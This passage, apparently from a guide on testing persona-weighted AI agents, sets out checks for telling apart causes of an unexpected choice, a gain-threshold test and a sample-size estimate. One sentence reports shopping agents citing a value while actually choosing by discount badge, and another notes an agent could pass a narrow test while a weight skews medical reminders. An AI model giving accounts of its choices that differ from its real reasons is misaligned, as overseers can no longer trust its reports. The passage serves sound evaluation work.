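If a persona's value vector gives comfort a high weight, that weight could affect how carefully the agent follows a medical reminder. The agent would still pass a test that checks only whether it still shows its top value late in the day.

### How to tell the causes apart

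The agent that cleans instead of playing can serve as a test case. Each check below changes only one thing about the situation.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Repeat the run without changes | The agent sometimes plays and sometimes cleans |
| Wording | Paraphrase the prompt and reorder the options | The choice changes more than it does between identical runs |
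| A gap between answering and acting | Ask which plan suits the persona, then let the agent act | It picks playing when asked, but cleans |
| A persona that never took hold | Swap the two weights | It behaves the same way from the first step with either set |
| The model's own tendency | Remove the weights | It cleans even more often without them |
| The harness | Run the same model and weights in different software | It plays in one harness and cleans in another |
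| Drift | Compare a fresh agent with one late in a long run | Only the second one cleans |

The agent needs to know how much each plan would gain, because a wrong estimate could be mistaken for any of these causes. Agents on shopping sites often mentioned a value and then chose a product because it had a discount badge, so an agent's explanation of its choice can't replace the checks.

Swapping the weights can't always show whether the persona has no effect or an effect too weak to overcome the model's own tendency, because the agent may clean with either set of weights in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher can gradually raise the gain from playing until the agent switches from cleaning to playing. If it switches at a lower gain with the pleasure-loving weights than with no weights, the persona has some influence, but not enough to change the original choice. If it switches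 at the same gain, the weights have no detectable effect.

In the drift check, both agents should start with the same mess, hunger and tiredness, because these legitimately affect the choice. The fresh agent should also receive a list of what the other agent has already done, because after three rounds of a board game, a fourth adds little pleasure, and cleaning may be the best choice under the stated weights.

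One run per condition is too few to show much. If an agent plays on 90% of evenings under one condition and 60% under another, you need about 30 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
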